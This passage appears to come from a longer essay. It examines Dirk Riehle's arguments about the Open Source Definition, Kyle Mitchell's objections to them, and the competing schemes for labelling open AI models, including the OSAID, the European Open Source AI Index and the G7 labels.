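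Riehle calls the Open Source Definition (OSD) a "practical and sharp tool for making decisions". When somebody submits a new licence to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), people on its mailing lists argue about whether it meets the OSD's ten criteria. If it passes, the OSI adds it to a list on its website. Riehle calls a listing a "stamp of approval", because any program released under that licence can then benefit from open source's good reputation without anyone having to review the program itself.

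The reviewers' job is manageable because the OSD covers so little. It applies only to the artifact, so they don't have to investigate how a vendor runs its projects. It also forbids discrimination between uses or users, so they don't have to decide which restrictions are justified. Riehle notes both features but doesn't connect them to the ease of review, although he comes close when he says a test of open governance would be hard to write.

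Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who once proposed a licence to the OSI, thinks this account is too flattering. In *Copyleft Intolerance and the Defining-Open Mind Trap*, his reply to Riehle's column, he says the OSD is vague where it matters. Both sides in a review often cite the same words, and the winning interpretation looks inevitable only afterwards. Under its own rules, the OSI is not bound by its past approvals of similar terms. Mitchell also denies that the OSI's list settles what is open source. It had a little over 70 licences when he wrote, while a list of permissive licences he works on had more than 180. The OSI has declined to approve licences it thought too similar to existing ones.

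The gaps in the list barely weaken Riehle's argument, since approval can be reliable even if many good licences never receive it. But he overstates the case when he calls the mailing lists "the arbiter and decider" of whether a licence is open source.

Vagueness is a more serious problem, especially for AI. The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets its standard for data information in terms of a "substantially equivalent" system, and reasonable people could argue for a long time about what counts as one. It is much easier to check whether a dataset is available for download. The Open Source Initiative also says it will review only legal documents, not individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. For software that is usually enough, because anyone can see whether the source code is there. But an approved licence on a model doesn't show whether the developer described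 its data properly, so approval is worth less for AI than for software. Riehle himself has not applied his standard to the OSAID.

### Pressure to change the definition

Some enthusiasts want the Open Source Definition (OSD) to require open governance. Riehle suggests that the Apache Way, a set of principles for running open source projects, could be a starting point. But he notes that companies pay for most open source development, and that attacks on their business strategies have won little support.

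Others want to use licences to prevent harm. In 2020 Riehle suspected that people who described ethically licensed code as open source wanted to "ride the goodwill" of the term. Mitchell (2020) answered in *This Mess We're In* that the GNU General Public License (GPL), one of the best-known open source licences, is itself an ethical licence. Richard Stallman promoted the GPL, a copyleft licence, on openly ethical grounds, and it stops companies from distributing closed versions of a program. Mitchell says that, on a plain reading, it discriminates against a use and a group of users, yet the OSI accepts it. He also asks whether open source once rode on the goodwill of free software.

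The GPL still differs from a ban on certain uses, because it sets a condition that any company can meet. A company that shares its changes can even sell the program in competition with its author. If a licence bans military use, an army can comply only by not using the software. Mitchell considers the distinction between a condition and a restriction a word game. He has a point for a firm whose business depends on secret code, but most other users keep rights under the GPL that a ban would take away.

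Vendors want the OSD to admit source-available licences, which Riehle opposes. Some of these licences turn into an ordinary open source licence once the code is two years old, but he says they still discriminate until then. In February 2024, GitButler, a company that makes a tool for managing versions of code, published its code under the Functional Source License (FSL), which forbids competing with the vendor, and called the result open source. Riehle (2024), in *What about skipping the “open source” part in commercial open source?*, predicted that this would fail, as earlier attempts had. He was more interested in GitButler's move straight from closed source to source-available, since vendors normally build a community under a proper open source licence first.

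Chad Whitacre, who co-wrote the FSL, defended it on one of the OSI's mailing lists. A vendor could keep competitors away with a strict copyleft licence such as the AGPL, but Whitacre (2024), in *What's wrong with the AGPL?*, argued that users would then risk having to disclose their own code. The FSL doesn't create that risk, so a company that doesn't want to compete with GitButler might prefer it even though it isn't an open source licence.

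In 2023 Riehle forecast that the OSI would not compromise on discrimination, and that vendors would have to pry the definition from its "cold dead hands". His forecast was about software, but it also fits what the OSI did with AI ten months later. Version 1.0 of the OSAID requires developers to let people use a system for any purpose, and the OSI left questions of safety and responsible use to governments and other discussions. The bitter argument was over training data, which his forecast did not cover.

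### Different names for different things

Riehle often responds to a dispute about a word by proposing another word. In his 2020 post *Please Help Keep our Language Precise*, he asked people not to call single-vendor open source "closed source". He offered "neo-proprietary" instead, which indicates that one owner controls the software without suggesting that the code is secret. In 2026, he gave journalists similar advice in *How to talk about open source without making a mess*, asking them to distinguish open source software, which people can download, from an open source solution, which a vendor sells. He also asked them to say whether a community or a single company controls the software.

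Mitchell doubted that the 2020 plea would work. He argued that people who say "the new closed source" want to make a competitor look bad and have no use for a neutral term. He also asked where Firefox belongs on Riehle's chart of licences and processes. Thousands of people have contributed to the browser, but Mozilla does much of the work, so Firefox doesn't fit neatly on either the open or the closed side.

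Later events partly support Mitchell. A blog post quoted in the comments under Riehle's plea uses "neo-proprietary" as another name for "proprietary software in hiding", the kind of accusation Riehle wanted to avoid. Precision is also hard to maintain. Riehle confused GitButler's licence with a different one, and Whitacre began a message to the OSI's list by correcting him.

"Open model" may gain more acceptance than "neo-proprietary", because it sounds like praise and companies have less reason to resist it. With "open model" and "open source AI", Riehle has extended his naming habit to AI, but he has not said whether releases that fall between the two should have their own names.

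Riehle's advice to journalists suggests that he might accept several labels. He grades the control that users get from open source, which he calls digital sovereignty, but not open source itself. A public agency has full sovereignty if it runs community open source software itself, less if it runs a vendor's open source product, and least if it uses the vendor's cloud service. Someone could treat AI the same way, with a strict meaning for "open source AI" and a separate scale for what users can do with each release.

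### Certifying vendors

Riehle wants users to have information about vendors that the OSD can't provide, but he would keep it separate from the OSD. In 2023 he proposed a foundation that would write standards of good commercial behaviour and certify vendors that met them. Vendors could also lose their certification. When a reader asked in 2024 who should do this, he said a non-profit, and added with a winking emoji that it could even be UL or TÜV, which test product safety.

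The idea grew out of a pledge he had drafted for venture-funded vendors. In the model text of *The Commercial Open Source Pledge* (Riehle, 2019), the company says frankly that it wants to earn as much as possible for its shareholders, that nobody may use its product to compete with it, and that critical parts of its development will always be closed. Good behaviour here mainly means announcing a commercial plan and sticking to it. A small charity choosing a database might find such a promise more useful than a licence, since it would know what to expect. But Riehle later admitted that the pledge had not gained much support, and a certificate would also depend on vendors wanting it.

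Riehle has not extended this proposal to openness in AI. The certificate he suggested in 2026 for AI products would cover political bias. A foundation could also check whether developers had released the components they claimed, which the OSI declines to do, but that is an extrapolation.

### One model, five designs

If a company released a model's weights, training code and inference code under the Apache 2.0 licence but disclosed nothing about the training data, Riehle would most likely call it an open model, because a component is missing. Others have proposed at least five ways of classifying such a release.

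Under the OSI's definition, a system either qualifies or doesn't. Bruce Perens would apply the OSD directly instead of a new definition, treating the training data as source code. In the LWN comment thread *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it* (2024), a volunteer called zack, who helped draft the OSAID, described trying to persuade the OSI to use either two terms or four numbered levels based on whether the data was open, public, obtainable or private. The European Open Source AI Index scores 15 features of each system separately. It developed from the 14-feature survey in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024).

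| Design | Result for this model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The OSI's pass or fail | Not open source AI | No data information |
| Perens's use of the OSD | Not open source | Part of the source code is missing |
| Two terms | "Open weight" | Nobody else can get the data |
| Four levels | Unclear | Outsiders can't tell which class the data belongs to |
| European index | Good marks for weights and code, poor marks for data | It scores each feature separately |

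The OSI and Perens agree about this model, but if the company published a detailed description of private data, the OSI could accept the model while Perens would still object that the data was missing. The Free Software Foundation is also strict about data, but it treats what to call a system and whether people should use it as separate questions. It told The New Stack that it cannot call a machine learning application free unless all its training data is free too. Yet it accepts that using a non-free system to diagnose disease could be "ethically excusable".

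The four levels need a rule that a developer must describe its data before claiming any level. Otherwise, the most secretive companies could claim level 4. Zack argued for both proposals and lost, but still thought the OSAID was "better than nothing".

Mitchell has a different objection to the OSI's design. In *Open Source When We Say So*, he points out that the OSAID requires "OSI-approved" terms, whereas the OSD never mentions the OSI. A company could publish all its data, code and weights under a new licence that allowed everything, and the result would still not be open source AI until the OSI approved the licence. The OSI says it wrote "terms" rather than "licence" for the weights because nobody yet knows what legal instrument they need, but that doesn't explain why its own approval should be part of the definition. In practice, a company can avoid this problem by choosing a licence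 the OSI has already approved. But Mitchell is right about the principle, and Riehle's one-sentence definition of open source software avoids the problem because it depends only on the rights people receive.

### Do degrees of openness help openwashers?

The OSI's supporters have a practical objection to scales. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one of them told the researchers behind the index that formalising degrees of openness plays "exactly into the hands of the open washers". If openness has degrees, a company can release very little and still call its model somewhat open source. The same supporter compared this to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s. The OSI's post *There are no “Degrees of Open”* likewise rejects the idea of "80% open" software, and OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, says gradients distract from whether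 people have the four freedoms.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a single test can mislead people too. They surveyed more than 45 systems and found that many were "open weight" at best, though their makers often called them "open source". The index compares openness to press freedom, which has legal, political and social parts that one number can't fully describe. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* similarly argues for examining each component, because people need different components to inspect a system than to build on it.

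An index that scores components separately still needs thresholds. The European Open Source AI Index treats disclosure of training data as satisfactory if a developer provides a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A list of sources would not let the hospital with the fraudulent drug trial retrain its model. An overall ranking can also hide a legal problem. In August 2026 the index listed BLOOMZ, which is based on BLOOM, one place above OLMo. The OSI had found that OLMo met its definition and that BLOOM needed different legal terms to do so.

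However, a threshold and a scale can be used together. The forum post contained a request that the researchers add a column showing whether each system passed the OSAID, but no request to remove the other columns. Even the Open Source Initiative, in the same 2025 report where it calls open source a "binary gate threshold", welcomed IBM and DeepSeek releasing more of the training code for Granite and R1. Neither model meets its definition of open source AI, so it clearly considers some systems that fail the definition better than others.

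In May 2026 the OSI helped to produce a set of labels that combines the two. Digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a common vocabulary for AI openness after what the Open Source Initiative (2026) describes as a three-month partnership. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* explains the four labels:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** everything is available under an open source licence, including the training data.
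- **Open Source AI:** the full training code is available, but some data may be missing.
- **Open Weights:** the weights and some code are available under an open source licence.
- **Weights Available:** the weights and some code are available, but the licence restricts their use.

According to a summary by jomaris (2026), developers may withhold data under the "Open Source AI" label only if publishing it is legally or technically impossible. The company in the example, which chose to keep its data secret, would therefore have to use the "Open Weights" label instead.

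RedMonk, an analyst firm, applied the labels to 68 prominent models and found that 28 were closed, 20 were Open Weights and 20 were Weights Available. None qualified for either label containing "open source". RedMonk thinks this could be a good outcome, since companies could enjoy the "halo of open" without weakening the term "open source". It left out OLMo and Pythia, which publish their data but which it considered less competitive.

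Like Riehle, the G7 reserves "open source" for the fullest releases and gives the others their own names. It also separates openly licensed models, such as many in the Qwen family, from restricted ones such as Llama. Riehle insists on that distinction in software, but his two terms for AI don't reflect it.
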